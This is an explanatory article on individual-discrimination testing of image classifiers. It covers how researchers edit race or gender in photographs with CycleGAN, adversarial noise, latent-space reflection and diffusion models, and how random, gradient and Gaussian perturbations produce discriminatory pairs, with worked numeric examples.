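# Generating Image Pairs to Test Classifiers for Individual Discrimination

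## What is an individual discrimination test, and why is it harder with images?

An individual discrimination test checks whether a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) gives different answers for two people who differ only in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or gender that should not change the prediction. The tester copies one person's data, changes only the protected attribute in the copy, and runs the classifier on both versions. If the predictions differ, the two versions form a discriminatory pair. Software engineers first built these tests for tables of personal data, where a tester can change a loan applicant's race by editing one cell. In 2021 researchers extended the tests to photographs, which are harder to alter this way because no single value in a photograph records the person's race.

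### What the classifier computes

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). In their Stanford lectures on computer vision, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) give the example of an 800 by 600 pixel picture of a cat, which takes 1.44 million numbers. They use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between those numbers and the cat that a person sees. An image classifier puts the numbers through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for each label on a fixed list, then predicts the label with the highest probability. The labels may be nine age bands, or only "smiling" and "not smiling".

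Each picture is then a point in a space with one dimension for every number, and a small change to the picture is a small step in that space. The decision boundary is the set of points where the most probable label changes. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, draw discrimination as two points that differ only in gender and lie on opposite sides of the boundary. If a pair is far from the boundary, both members will usually get the same label. If it is close, a slight change to the pair may move only one member across, so a tester who wants many discriminatory pairs has good reason to look there.

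Gradients help with the search. A classifier's loss measures how badly its probabilities fit a given label, and the loss gradient lists how fast the loss rises when each input number goes up a little. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, illustrate such slopes with f(x) = x². Raising x from 2 to 2.001 raises f by 0.004001, so the slope is about 4.001, against an exact value of 4. A photograph has one slope per colour value. Search methods often use only the sign of each slope to decide whether to raise or lower that value to make the current label less secure. Computing the exact gradient requires access to the classifier's weights, which makes a test white-box. A black-box test uses only the classifier's outputs, but it can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input, as in the example above.

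### A loan application with one cell changed

A convenient small example comes from Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*. They imagine a bank program that reads an applicant's details, including a race that is either green or purple, and decides whether to lend. With invented figures, a discriminatory pair might look like this:

| | Race | Income | Savings | Employed | Loan requested | Decision |
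|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | green | 40,000 | 5,000 | yes | 10,000 | give loan |
| Changed row | purple | 40,000 | 5,000 | yes | 10,000 | do not give loan |

Rows x and x′ form a discriminatory pair for a classifier D if they have the same value in every unprotected column, they differ in at least one protected column, and D(x) ≠ D(x′). Wang and colleagues use this definition, and other work on tabular data uses it with small variations.

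Software testing usually requires an oracle, an independent source of correct answers, but nobody has one for who deserves a loan. An individual discrimination test doesn't need one, as Galhotra and colleagues point out, because the two answers only have to match. A mismatch shows that the answer depends on the attribute, but not whether that dependence is wrong. A program that tells cats from dogs, for example, should respond to the difference between them. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand, without help from the test, which attributes should make no difference.

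### Individuals and groups

If the bank deletes the race column, the two rows above become identical and the program passes, but it could still disadvantage one race. Udeshi and colleagues give the example of ethnic groups that live in particular parts of a city, where an address can reveal ethnicity to a lender that never asks about it. Detecting this requires checking group fairness, which means equal rates between groups. If 30 percent of applicants under 40 get a loan and 40 percent of those over 40 do, the group gap is 10 percentage points.

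Comparing group rates can also miss discrimination. In Galhotra and colleagues' example, the program may favour the green applicant in one pair and the purple applicant in another, so the two cases cancel out in the group rates. Or it may lend to a random 30 percent of purple applicants and to the 30 percent of green applicants with the most savings. Both groups then receive loans at the same rate, even though the program chooses applicants differently in each.

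Galhotra and colleagues prove that, for tables, the group gap can never exceed the share of inputs whose answer changes with the attribute, provided that the count covers every possible combination of values once. A program with no discriminatory pairs therefore has no group gap. In the loan example, each green applicant has a purple twin, and pairs with matching answers add nothing to the gap. If 23 percent of green applicants and 65 percent of purple ones get loans, at least 42 percent of the pairs must get different answers.

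Real applicants, however, do not have every combination of attributes. If older people have more savings on average, a program that considers only income and savings will lend to them more often, even though there are no discriminatory pairs. Du and Chen (2025) note in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* that individual and group fairness can still go together on tabular data, but recent evidence from photographs shows cases where they don't.

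In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, then tested them on pairs in which an image-editing model had changed the person's apparent sex. An ordinary classifier changed its answer on 10.26 percent of the pairs, and one trained with a penalty for disagreement within pairs did so on 2.53 percent. But the group gap, which here compares the answers for men and women with the same true hair colour, grew from 47.10 to 51.01 points. On a second set of photographs, with smiling as the label, the same training reduced the changed answers from 18.06 to 9.20 percent, while the group gap rose from 7.66 to 8.74 points.

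Their explanation is that sex in photographs is correlated with features such as hair length, which a proper edit leaves unchanged. A classifier that relies on hair length can therefore treat both members of every pair alike and still treat men and women differently overall. Hair length has the same role here as savings in the bank example. So a good score on pairs is not evidence of equal rates across groups, at least for images.

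### Why photographs are harder

*Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) adapts the definition to images as part of a testing framework called DeepFAIT. Let x be a photograph of a person with one value of the protected attribute, say female, and let T be a transformation that changes that value, say to male, while preserving all other information. The pair x and x′ = T(x) is discriminatory if M(x) ≠ M(x′), where M is the classifier. Taken strictly, a classifier is individually fair only if no photograph produces such a pair. Few classifiers could meet that standard, and in practice researchers report the number or share of discriminatory pairs.

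The formula is much like the one for tables, and the difficulty is all in T. Anyone can check that two table rows differ in only one column by reading them. Zhang and colleagues call the attribute in an image "hidden", since no number in the grid stands for race or gender. *NeuronFair* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem as finding which pixels relate to gender and then working out how to alter them so that the gender changes. The census table used in that paper and many others has 13 columns. Its tiny face images have 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values, and gender shows in a great many of them at once. Jung and colleagues list nine traits that mark sex in a face, including facial hair, jawline, brow ridge, lip fullness and hairline. Altering any of these also means redrawing the skin and shadows around it.

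A tester can't photograph the same person with the other sex's features, because that person does not exist, so the picture has to be made, usually with a generative image model. Photographs of different people are a poor substitute. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, point out that race and gender in real photographs vary together with background, clothing, pose and lighting. If a model predicts a higher salary for one person than for another, the reason may be that the first person was photographed in an office.

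The attribute itself is also harder to define in images. A table records a person's sex or race as an entry that stays the same after a haircut. A photograph shows only appearance, so someone has to judge which visible features belong to the attribute and which count as "everything else". For example, Jung and colleagues included makeup among the features that an edit could acceptably change, although it is not a sex characteristic, because their editing model tended to remove it when making a face more masculine. That was reasonable, but it means that a classifier may change its answer because the makeup was removed.

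### From random sampling to gradients

The early methods worked on tables and did not have these problems. Changing the attribute meant editing one value, so the effort went into searching for rows to test, since there are too many to try them all. Du and Chen put the number of possible rows for one 19-column table at 4.13 × 10¹⁵.

Themis, the tool that Galhotra and colleagues published in 2017, draws rows at random and tries other values of the protected attribute in each. It stops when its estimate of the share of discriminatory inputs has a small enough margin of error. In 2018 Udeshi and colleagues added a second stage in their tool Aequitas. After random sampling finds a discriminatory row, Aequitas searches nearby rows, typically by moving one unprotected value up or down by 1, because a classifier whose output varies smoothly will probably discriminate against near neighbours as well.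 Random sampling is quite good at finding a first case. If one row in a hundred is discriminatory, 300 draws will hit at least one with a probability of about 95 percent. It is much worse at collecting many cases from one small region of the input space.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling*, introduced a method called ADF that uses the classifier's gradient to push rows towards the decision boundary. ADF also has a broad stage and a local one. On tables, they reported that it found far more discriminatory pairs in less time. A longer version of the paper, *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), extended ADF to text. Text is harder than a table because words depend on their context, but a program can still find and replace the attribute, such as the name of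 a country from a list of 160.

In 2021, DeepFAIT and NeuronFair extended these tests to images. In NeuronFair, Zheng and colleagues tested face detectors, which decide whether a picture contains a face, and guided their gradient search by the neurons whose activity differed most between the two images in a pair. In DeepFAIT, Zhang and colleagues tested one network that recognises celebrities and another that estimates age, and compared random, gradient and noise methods on the same images. Researchers have since used pairs to test newer vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Chen and colleagues made 480 edited versions of 48 real photographs and used them to test GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models on questions about income, education and salary.

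### Two changes to every pair

The table methods already contain the trick that the image methods depend on. Du and Chen illustrate it with two rows in which the first value is the protected one:

(0, 7, 4, 5, 1) and (1, 7, 4, 5, 1)

If the classifier gives both rows the same answer, the tester changes the unprotected values in both of them identically and tries again:

(0, 2, 8, 5, 3) and (1, 2, 8, 5, 3)

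An image test does this in two steps. The attribute edit turns x into x′, and the two pictures make up the seed pair. The tester then adds the same pixel change, the perturbation p, to both pictures and compares M(x + p) with M(x′ + p). If the perturbations differed, they might themselves cause a difference between the answers. Zheng and colleagues use separate symbols for the change that flips the gender and the change that flips the decision.

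Applying the same perturbation to two images can make a classifier label them differently, even if it gave them the same label before. Suppose a classifier labels an image "smiling" whenever its probability for smiling is above 0.5, and gives 0.70 for the original and 0.62 for the edited version, so both are labeled "smiling". A perturbation that lowers each probability by 0.15 leaves 0.55 and 0.47, and only the original is still labeled "smiling". The edit had already created a gap of 0.08 between the two probabilities, and the perturbation moved them to opposite sides of the threshold. In real networks, the same perturbation p can also shift the two probabilities by different amounts.

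Random generation chooses p by picking pixels and directions at random, gradient-based generation follows the signs of the loss gradient, and Gaussian-noise injection draws each pixel's change from a normal distribution. In DeepFAIT, all three start from seed pairs that the classifier has so far treated alike. A tester can also omit p and directly compare the classifier's outputs for a photograph and its edited version, as Jung and colleagues do. Adding p yields many more discriminatory pairs from the same photographs, but it does not repair the edit. If T lengthened the hair while changing the gender, the hair will still be longer in x′ + p, however p was chosen.

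## How can race or gender be changed in a photograph while the rest is kept?

The attribute edit T must change the apparent race or gender and leave everything else alone, which is hard to do together. Pasting in a stranger's face, for example, would change the apparent race or gender but also the rest of the face. Researchers have tried four methods: training generators to translate faces from one group to another, adding faint noise that flips an attribute classifier's output, moving through the internal coordinates of a face generator, and redrawing the picture with text-guided editors.

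### Translating faces with CycleGAN

For DeepFAIT, Zhang and colleagues used CycleGAN, a kind of generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph from the training set. CycleGAN has two of each. For gender, a generator T turns pictures of women into pictures of men, and a return generator R does the reverse. One discriminator, D_m, examines male faces, and the other, D_f, examines female faces. Training requires only a collection of women's faces and an unrelated collection of men's faces, not photographs of the same person in both versions.

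Three kinds of loss shape the generators. The adversarial loss for T is

L_GAN = E[log(1 − D_m(T(x)))] + E[log D_m(y)]

where x is a photograph of a woman, y is a photograph of a man, and E is the average over the training images. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this sum and the generator to lower it. Suppose D_m gives a real man's photograph a probability of 0.9 and an edited woman's photograph only 0.2. The sum is then log 0.8 + log 0.9, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until its picture scores 0.7, the sum falls to log 0.3 + log 0.9, or about −1.31. This loss makes the output resemble the men in the training set. Nothing in it requires the output to resemble the woman in the input.

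The identity loss links the edited version to the original photograph by penalizing the size of the pixel difference between them, ‖T(x) − x‖. Every change increases this loss, so it discourages the intended changes as well as the unwanted ones.

The cycle-consistency loss measures a round trip. If T turns a woman's picture into a man's and R turns the result back, the final picture should match the first one, so the loss is ‖R(T(x)) − x‖, plus the same quantity for men's pictures sent the other way. (The formula in the DeepFAIT paper leaves out "− x", but the explanation beside it makes clear that the round trip should recover the original.)

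Zhang and colleagues gave the identity losses a weight of 5 and the cycle losses a weight of 10, against 1 for the adversarial losses:

L = L_GAN(T) + L_GAN(R) + 5 × (identity losses) + 10 × (cycle losses)

With these weights, if the differences are averages per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, an edit that shifts the values by 0.05 on average adds 0.25 to the total. A round trip that misses the original by 0.05 adds 0.5.

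The heavily weighted cycle loss gives limited protection against unwanted changes because it measures only the result of the round trip. If T always darkens the lighting a little when it makes a face male, and R always brightens it by the same amount on the way back, the change adds nothing to the cycle loss. Only the identity loss penalizes the darker lighting. If the men's photographs in the training set are darker on average, darkening the image also lowers the adversarial loss. The same applies to any other difference between the two collections that the return generator can undo.

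The choice of training photographs therefore matters. Zhang and colleagues trained the gender generators on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, and the race generators on BUPT-Transferface, a face dataset intended for research on racial discrimination. They trained each race generator on faces of a single gender and each gender generator on faces of a single race. Otherwise, a race generator trained on a collection with more men in one racial group could have learned to change gender as well.

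This precaution is sensible, but it deals with only one correlated feature. Jung and colleagues point out that most blond people in CelebA are women and that most of the men are not blond. A discriminator trained on those men gets few blond examples, so a generator can make its output more convincing by darkening the hair. Makeup and hair length raise the same problem. Zhang and colleagues then applied the trained generators to photographs from two other datasets, VGGFace and FairFace, where lighting and poses may differ from those in the training photographs.

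They acknowledge some of this in their discussion of limitations, where they say that the transformation may alter the lighting and the features that carry a person's unique identity. They call changing the attribute while keeping as much other information as possible "still an open problem". Altered identity is a particular problem for their tests because one of the two networks they tested recognises celebrities, and an edit that makes someone look like a different person could change which answer is correct.

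### Adding noise that flips an attribute classifier

In NeuronFair, Zheng and colleagues trained gender and race classifiers and used no image generator. They started with a face detector, whose convolutional layers extract visual features from the picture and whose final block uses those features to decide whether the picture contains a face. They attached a second final block to the same convolutional layers, froze those layers, and trained only the new block to recognise gender or race. The gender classifiers were right on 92.80 percent of pictures in one dataset and 94.40 percent in the other. The race classifiers were right on 94.30 and 94.20 percent.

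The attribute edit then takes one step with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard way of making a network misclassify an image:

Δ = ε × sign(∇J(x, y))

Here y is the person's recorded gender, J is the gender classifier's loss, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and ε is the step size. Each colour value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by ε, whichever makes the recorded gender less probable. The edit counts as successful if the gender classifier labels x + Δ differently from x.

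Even a very small ε can be enough because so many values can move. A simple gender classifier might multiply each of the 12,288 colour values in a small face image by a weight and add up the results to get a score, the log-odds of "female". If the weights have an average size of 0.02 and every value moves by 0.01, or one percent of its range, in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 12,288 × 0.02 × 0.01, or about 2.46. This reduces a probability of 0.80 to about 0.25.

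Shukla, Srikanth and colleagues (2024), who have developed the idea furthest, intend the changes to be invisible to people. *Utilizing Adversarial Examples for Bias Mitigation and Accuracy Enhancement* defines adversarial images as ones that deceive a network but not humans. The researchers use FGSM and a repeated version of it, projected gradient descent, to make "attribute-specific adversarial counterfactuals", which mislead a gender classifier but keep the look of the original. The noise sizes in their main comparison were 0.01 and 0.001. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the larger size is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The smaller is a quarter of one step, so rounding would remove it if someone saved the picture in the usual format.

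A viewer sees the same woman in both images of such a pair. Her hair, her identity and the lighting are preserved, which no other method can guarantee, but so is her apparent gender. The change is in how one classifier labels her gender. The pair can still show that a network's decision responds to internal features it also uses to recognise gender, but not how the network would treat the woman if she looked like a man. Zheng and colleagues used the gender classifier to confirm each flip and do not report having people check the images.

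They concede that noise aimed at one attribute may also change another. They argue that such noise transfers poorly, so a slight change to the other attribute will not affect the generation of discriminatory pairs. This argument is weak for their own design, because noise that alters features in the shared convolutional layers reaches every block attached to those layers. Shukla and colleagues rely on this effect. Their gender and smile classifiers differ only in the last layer. They make each image to mislead the gender classifier, then rank it by how badly it misleads the smile classifier.

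The FGSM images are meant for retraining classifiers, not testing them. On CelebA, retraining a smile classifier on them raised its accuracy from 84.29 to 91.91 percent and reduced a measure of the gap in error rates between men and women from 0.088 to 0.050. For a big-nose classifier, the same measure rose slightly, from 0.332 to 0.354. So the images can be useful for training even though they don't show a person of another gender.

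Shukla and colleagues chose noise because they distrusted visible edits. In their example, StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates realistic faces, produced female versions of faces with darker lipstick and exaggerated smiles. Such an edit could invalidate a test of a smile classifier, since a larger smile is a legitimate reason to answer "smiling". They also object to it on ethical grounds, because heavy makeup and a big smile are a stereotype of women.

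### Reflecting a face in latent space

In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) make a visible edit without training a new translator. Their tool, LIMI, uses a ready-made GAN, whose generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a face. Nearby vectors produce similar faces, and earlier studies had found that a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, can roughly separate the vectors by a yes-or-no attribute. A hyperplane is the equivalent, in the many dimensions of a latent space, of a straight line in two dimensions.

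LIMI fits one hyperplane between the vectors that yield male faces and those that yield female faces. The hyperplane has the equation w·z + b = 0, where z is a latent vector, w is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the hyperplane, and b is a number that fixes its position. To change the gender of a face, LIMI reflects its latent vector to the other side:

z′ = z − 2(w·z + b)w

w·z + b is the distance from z to the hyperplane, positive on one side and negative on the other. Subtracting w times this distance from z would put z on the hyperplane, where the gender is ambiguous. Subtracting twice as much puts z equally far away on the opposite side.

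A two-dimensional example shows what stays the same. Let w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −0.8 and z = (4, 3). The signed distance from the line to z is 2.4 + 2.4 − 0.8 = 4, so z′ = (4, 3) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, −3.4). The signed distance to z′ is −0.48 − 2.72 − 0.8 = −4, which puts it equally far from the line on the other side. The position measured parallel to the line is −1.4 for both points. In the full latent space, the reflection also changes one coordinate and leaves all those at right angles to it unchanged.

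That guarantee is about the vectors, and it applies to the faces only if the directions for other attributes are at right angles to the one for gender. Suppose the direction along which smiles grow has a cosine of 0.25 with w. Moving a face 8 units against w then also moves it 2 units towards not smiling. If women smile more often than men in the photographs the generator learned from, the two directions will probably not be at right angles.

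In their image experiment, Xiao and colleagues used LIMI to test a smile detector. They generated faces with a pre-trained Progressive GAN, choosing latent vectors near the detector's decision boundary. In one hour they obtained about 5,000 discriminatory pairs from 50,000 test cases. In the examples they print, the detector labels the men "not smiling" and the women "smiling", and they conclude that it favours women when it predicts smiles. It may well do so, but the StyleGAN2 example shows that a GAN can enlarge a smile when it makes a face female, so some of the detector's answers could be correct. Xiao and colleagues present example pictures as evidence that the gender changes clearly, but they do not report how often the smile stays the same.

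Unlike the other methods, LIMI starts from randomly drawn latent vectors and generates both images in each pair, so neither is a photograph of a real person. To edit a real photograph this way, a tester would first have to find a latent vector that reproduces it, and any error in that step would add another difference between the photograph and its edited version.

### Editing with diffusion models

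A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts with random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, usually guided by a written description. The same process can edit an existing image if the model also receives the original as a guide or redraws only part of it.

Jung and colleagues used the first of these methods to make two test sets, CelebA-CF from the celebrity photographs in CelebA and LFW-CF from the news photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). They gave each photograph to InstructPix2Pix, a 2023 diffusion model that edits images, with the instruction "turn the woman into a man" or "turn the man into a woman". The model produced each 256 × 256 pixel picture in 50 steps.

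Two settings balance changing the attribute against keeping the rest. One sets how closely the result follows the original photograph, and the other sets how strongly it follows the instruction. For the test sets, Jung and colleagues used 1.8 for the photograph and 7.5 for the instruction. For extra images to train classifiers, which they did not filter, they used 7.5 for the photograph and 2.0 for the instruction. The method is not limited to one attribute, and they show a few examples with age and skin colour, but both test sets concern sex.

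Redrawing part of the frame is called inpainting. Lui, Chia and colleagues, in *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision* (2024), used it to test whether models recognise a person's occupation equally well across perceived races. Their procedure runs almost entirely without human help:

1. Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, generates 5,000 to 10,000 pictures for each of five occupations: car mechanic, chef, pilot, doctor and firefighter. The prompts mention distinctive clothing where it helps, such as a white coat and stethoscope for the doctor.
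2. A model that answers questions about pictures checks whether the occupation is present and whether the limbs look distorted. About 2,000 of the most realistic pictures per occupation go forward, minus any in black and white.
3. Two further models find the person and trace an outline, which becomes a mask.
4. The inpainting model redraws the area inside the mask four times, with "Black", "Caucasian", "Asian" or "Indian" added to the prompt.
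5. A race classifier trained on FairFace labels all four versions. The set survives only if every label matches the intended one.

Lui and colleagues then sampled 1,200 sets for each occupation, for a total of 24,000 images. They started from synthetic pictures because inpainting generally works better on them, and because mixing real and synthetic images could affect the results.

Only the part of the photograph outside the mask is kept. The background stays consistent across a set, so differences in a model's answers can't come from the kitchen or cockpit. But the mask covers the whole person, and the prompt asks only for a chef or pilot of a given race, so the face, build, expression and clothes can all change too. Lui and colleagues found that even the apparent gender sometimes changed. To check whether this mattered, they made a smaller set with the gender written into both prompts,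 and the four models they compared ranked in the same order of fairness. This supports the ranking, but the four versions are still closer to pictures of four people in the same job and place than to pictures of one individual.

The race classifier in the last step adds its own bias because it rejects any set in which a face doesn't look typical enough of its category, so the remaining faces are easy to classify. Lui and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that diffusion models may draw on a narrow range of appearances, especially for people of colour.

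### How many edits survive a human check

Jung and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often these edits go wrong. They showed every edited picture beside its original to five annotators, who marked the pair "correct" or "incorrect". Pairs with at least three "correct" votes were kept. Under the guidelines, annotators checked whether some of the listed sex traits had changed accurately and whether the other facial characteristics had stayed consistent. Five other people then examined the pairs that passed.

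| | CelebA-CF | LFW-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs | 720 | 632 |
| Pairs kept after the vote | 230 (32%) | 144 (23%) |
| Second panel: sex changed correctly | 96.52% | 98.61% |
| Second panel: other attributes preserved | 95.98% | 93.75% |

Roughly two thirds of the CelebA edits and three quarters of the LFW edits failed, even though Jung and colleagues had chosen the model for its quality. They had judged earlier GAN-based editors unreliable for testing because those editors too often produced poor images or made unintended changes.

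Many of the women in CelebA appear to be wearing makeup, and InstructPix2Pix tended to remove it, so the failure rate would probably have been even higher without the allowance for makeup.

The failures were also uneven in CelebA, where annotators rejected 57 percent of the edits that began with a woman and 80 percent of those that began with a man. Since the 720 original photographs were balanced by sex, about two thirds of the surviving pairs must begin with a woman. A classifier's score on CelebA-CF therefore depends more on edits that change women into men than on the reverse. For LFW, the paper gives rejection rates of 70 and 69 percent, which do not fit the 77 percent implied by its totals, so the split there is uncertain.

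The second panel's figures are reassuring, though limited. By majority vote, the panel found the sex unconvincing in only about eight of the 230 CelebA pairs and two of the 144 LFW pairs. The row for preserved attributes is harder to interpret. It averages just three attributes: blond hair, gray hair and smiling. Jung and colleagues left out others as too subjective, such as a big nose, or because the first panel had already dealt with them, such as a hat. The second panel did not rate hair length, apparent age or lighting separately. The annotators could also see the original photograph's recorded attributes while judging the edited one, which may have nudged them towards agreement.

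The raters probably worked fast as well. Jung and colleagues paid $360 in total at $18 an hour, which is 20 hours of work. If that covers both panels, each judgement took around five seconds. That is enough time to notice a botched face or a missing smile, but it may not be enough to notice slightly warmer skin or a softer shadow, either of which a classifier could detect.

Lui and colleagues instead showed crowdworkers 4,000 of their 24,000 images and asked whether the person had obvious quality problems, such as blurred features or extra limbs, and which identity group the person probably belonged to. The workers saw no quality problem in 85.1 percent of cases, ranging from 77.4 percent for mechanics to 91.5 percent for firefighters. They named the intended race in 91.0 percent of cases. The workers judged each picture on its own, not whether the rest of the person stayed the same between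 versions, so the survey has no equivalent of the last row in the table.

The DeepFAIT paper has no comparable check of either kind. Zhang and colleagues collected the race and gender of the celebrities in VGGFace from a fan website and corrected the entries by hand. This established what the original photographs showed, but they report no human assessment of how CycleGAN changed them. The share of DeepFAIT's seed pairs that would have passed a vote like the one for CelebA-CF is therefore unknown. A rate much above a third would be surprising, because a newer model did no better with simple instructions, but the rate would also depend on the photographs and the judges' standards.

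These percentages don't measure the error rate of image editors in 2026. InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion XL both date from 2023, and newer editors may keep far more of a face intact. A tester can check a newer editor in the same way, by showing several people each edited photograph next to its original and asking separately whether the attribute changed and whether anything else did. At the price Jung and colleagues paid, this costs less than a dollar per pair.

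## How do the gradient, random and noise methods perturb a pair?

In DeepFAIT, Zhang and colleagues look for a shared perturbation p that drives the outputs for a seed pair, x and x′, as far apart as possible:

maximise over p: M(x + p) − M(x′ + p)

The formula subtracts one output of M from another, but DeepFAIT defines M as returning a label, such as a celebrity's name, which can't be subtracted. The goal makes sense if M stands for a number, such as the probability of the original label. Even then it is hard to reach. Zhang and colleagues set nearly the same goal in ADF, the gradient method for tables and text on which DeepFAIT builds, and concede that it "can not be directly optimized". DeepFAIT offers three approximations, two of which choose p without using any information about the classifier.

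### The formulas and their settings

Random generation moves each colour value up by a fixed step, down by the same step, or not at all:

p_i = 5 × r_i, where r_i is −1, 0 or 1 at random

Here i numbers the colour values, and a step of 5 is about 2 percent of their range. Zhang and colleagues do not give the odds of the three outcomes, so the calculations below assume that they are equally likely and that each colour value is drawn separately. Themis generates whole table rows at random, but the image version makes small random changes to an existing photograph, because a grid of random colours would look like television static.

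Gradient-based generation uses the same step of 5 but takes the direction from the classifier's loss:

p_i = 5 × s_i if s_i = s′_i, and p_i = 0 otherwise

The sign s_i is +1 if raising colour value i of x would raise the loss for the label y, and −1 if it would lower the loss. s′_i is the corresponding sign for x′. A colour value changes only where the two signs agree, so each change raises the loss for y in both pictures, at least for small steps.

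The comparison of signs comes from ADF, which uses the gradients at both x and x′. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the search followed the gradient at x alone, as an ordinary adversarial attack does, x′ might be so close to x that both would cross the decision boundary together and their labels would stay equal. Using both gradients takes two gradient calculations per step. A black-box tester can estimate the gradients, as Wang and colleagues do, but for a photograph with 150,528 colour values, estimating each slope separately would take at least that many extra runs of the classifier for each picture at each step.

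Gaussian-noise injection draws each p_i from a normal distribution with the density

f(p_i) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(p_i − μ)² / (2σ²)), with mean μ = 0 and standard deviation σ = 7

About two thirds of the colour values change by less than 7 levels, and about one in twenty changes by more than 14. Zhang and colleagues chose this noise because cameras produce something like it in poor light or when the sensor is hot. A tester who splits a pair with Gaussian noise has therefore found a failure that a bad camera could plausibly cause, whereas no camera adds noise that follows the signs of a loss gradient.

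### Do the steps accumulate?

DeepFAIT allows at most 10 iterations per pair. In ADF, each iteration starts from the perturbed pair produced by the previous one, so the steps accumulate, and the search stops as soon as the two predictions differ. DeepFAIT adopts ADF's method for its gradient perturbation, so those steps presumably accumulate too.

Zhang and colleagues do not state whether each iteration of random generation or Gaussian noise continues from the last perturbed pair or returns to the seed pair. If each iteration returns to the seed pair, the tester gets ten separate tries with a perturbation of constant size. If the iterations accumulate, the perturbation grows, but slowly, because random steps partly cancel. The sum of ten random steps has √10, or about 3.2, times the standard deviation of one step, whereas ten gradient steps in the same direction add up to ten times one step.

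### A classifier with four inputs

An invented linear classifier that takes four colour values illustrates how the methods differ. It multiplies the values by weights of 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, adds up the results, subtracts 25 and predicts "positive" if the score is above 0.

Let x = (100, 80, 60, 40) and x′ = (100, 80, 50, 40). The attribute edit changed only the third value. The score of x is 20 − 8 + 18 + 4 − 25 = 9, and the score of x′ is 6, so both are positive.

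A gradient step weakens the "positive" prediction by lowering the three values with positive weights and raising the one with a negative weight. The perturbation is (−5, +5, −5, −5), so each score falls by 5 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 3.5.

| Gradient steps | Score of x | Score of x′ | Gap | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | positive, positive |
| 1 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | positive, positive |
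| 2 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | positive, negative |
| 3 | −1.5 | −4.5 | 3.0 | negative, negative |

After two steps the pair is discriminatory, and the search would stop there under ADF's rule. After a third step the predictions would agree again, this time on "negative".

A random step changes both scores by an amount with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.6. One step cannot split this pair, because the score of x′ has to fall by at least 6 and a single step can lower it by at most 3.5. That largest drop has a 1 in 81 chance, since all four draws have to come out right. If ten random steps accumulate, the total change has a standard deviation of 5.0, and a split becomes quite possible.

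Gaussian noise changes the scores with a standard deviation of about 2.7. It splits the pair if both scores fall by at least 6 but less than 9, which happens in about 1.3 percent of draws. At least one of ten separate draws would split the pair about 12 percent of the time.

The example also shows how a gradient search can miss a split. A pair splits only if a step leaves one score above 0 and the other not, so a smaller gap between the scores makes a split less likely. If the scores had been 9 and 8, two steps would have taken them to 2 and 1, and a third to −1.5 and −2.5, without splitting the pair. Further steps would not help, because ADF keeps y fixed as the true label and so continues to push both scores down. With a gap of 1 and a step of 3.5, only about 29 percent of starting positions lead to a split.

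This helps explain how ADF chooses x′ when the protected attribute has several values, as race does. ADF compares x with every alternative and picks the one whose output differs most from that of x, because a wider gap makes it easier to get the two outputs on opposite sides of the decision boundary. When the attribute has only two values, there is only one possible x′.

### What happens with a full-size photograph

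The advantage of the gradient grows with the number of colour values. Suppose a linear classifier has n weights, all of size a. In a gradient step every value pushes the score the same way, for a total change of 5na. In a random step each value contributes a change with a standard deviation of 5a√(2/3), and since the contributions partly cancel, their sum has a standard deviation of only 5a√(2n/3). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

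5na / (5a√(2n/3)) = √(3n/2)

With four inputs the ratio is about 2.4 (it was 2.2 in the example because the weights were unequal). VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the two network designs Zhang and colleagues tested, normally take images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 colour values and give a ratio of about 475. For Gaussian noise the ratio is 5√n/7, or about 277. So in a linear classifier of that size, a random step has practically no chance of matching the effect of a gradient step.

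A step can also be too large and move both pictures across the decision boundary. Suppose a linear smile classifier takes 12,288 colour values, each scaled from 0 to 1, and its weights all have magnitude 0.02. It gives the two pictures in a pair smile probabilities of 0.70 and 0.62, or log-odds of 0.85 and 0.49. One gradient step of 5 levels lowers both log-odds by 12,288 × 0.02 × 5/255, or about 4.8, which leaves both probabilities below 2 percent. Only a step between about 0.5 and 0.9 of a level would move just one picture across the boundary.

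Random steps and Gaussian noise, by contrast, change the log-odds of this pair too little. The log-odds of x′ must fall by 0.49 to cross the boundary, which is about 14 standard deviations of the change from a random step and 8 of the change from Gaussian noise. Both methods can succeed only with pairs that are already very close to the boundary.

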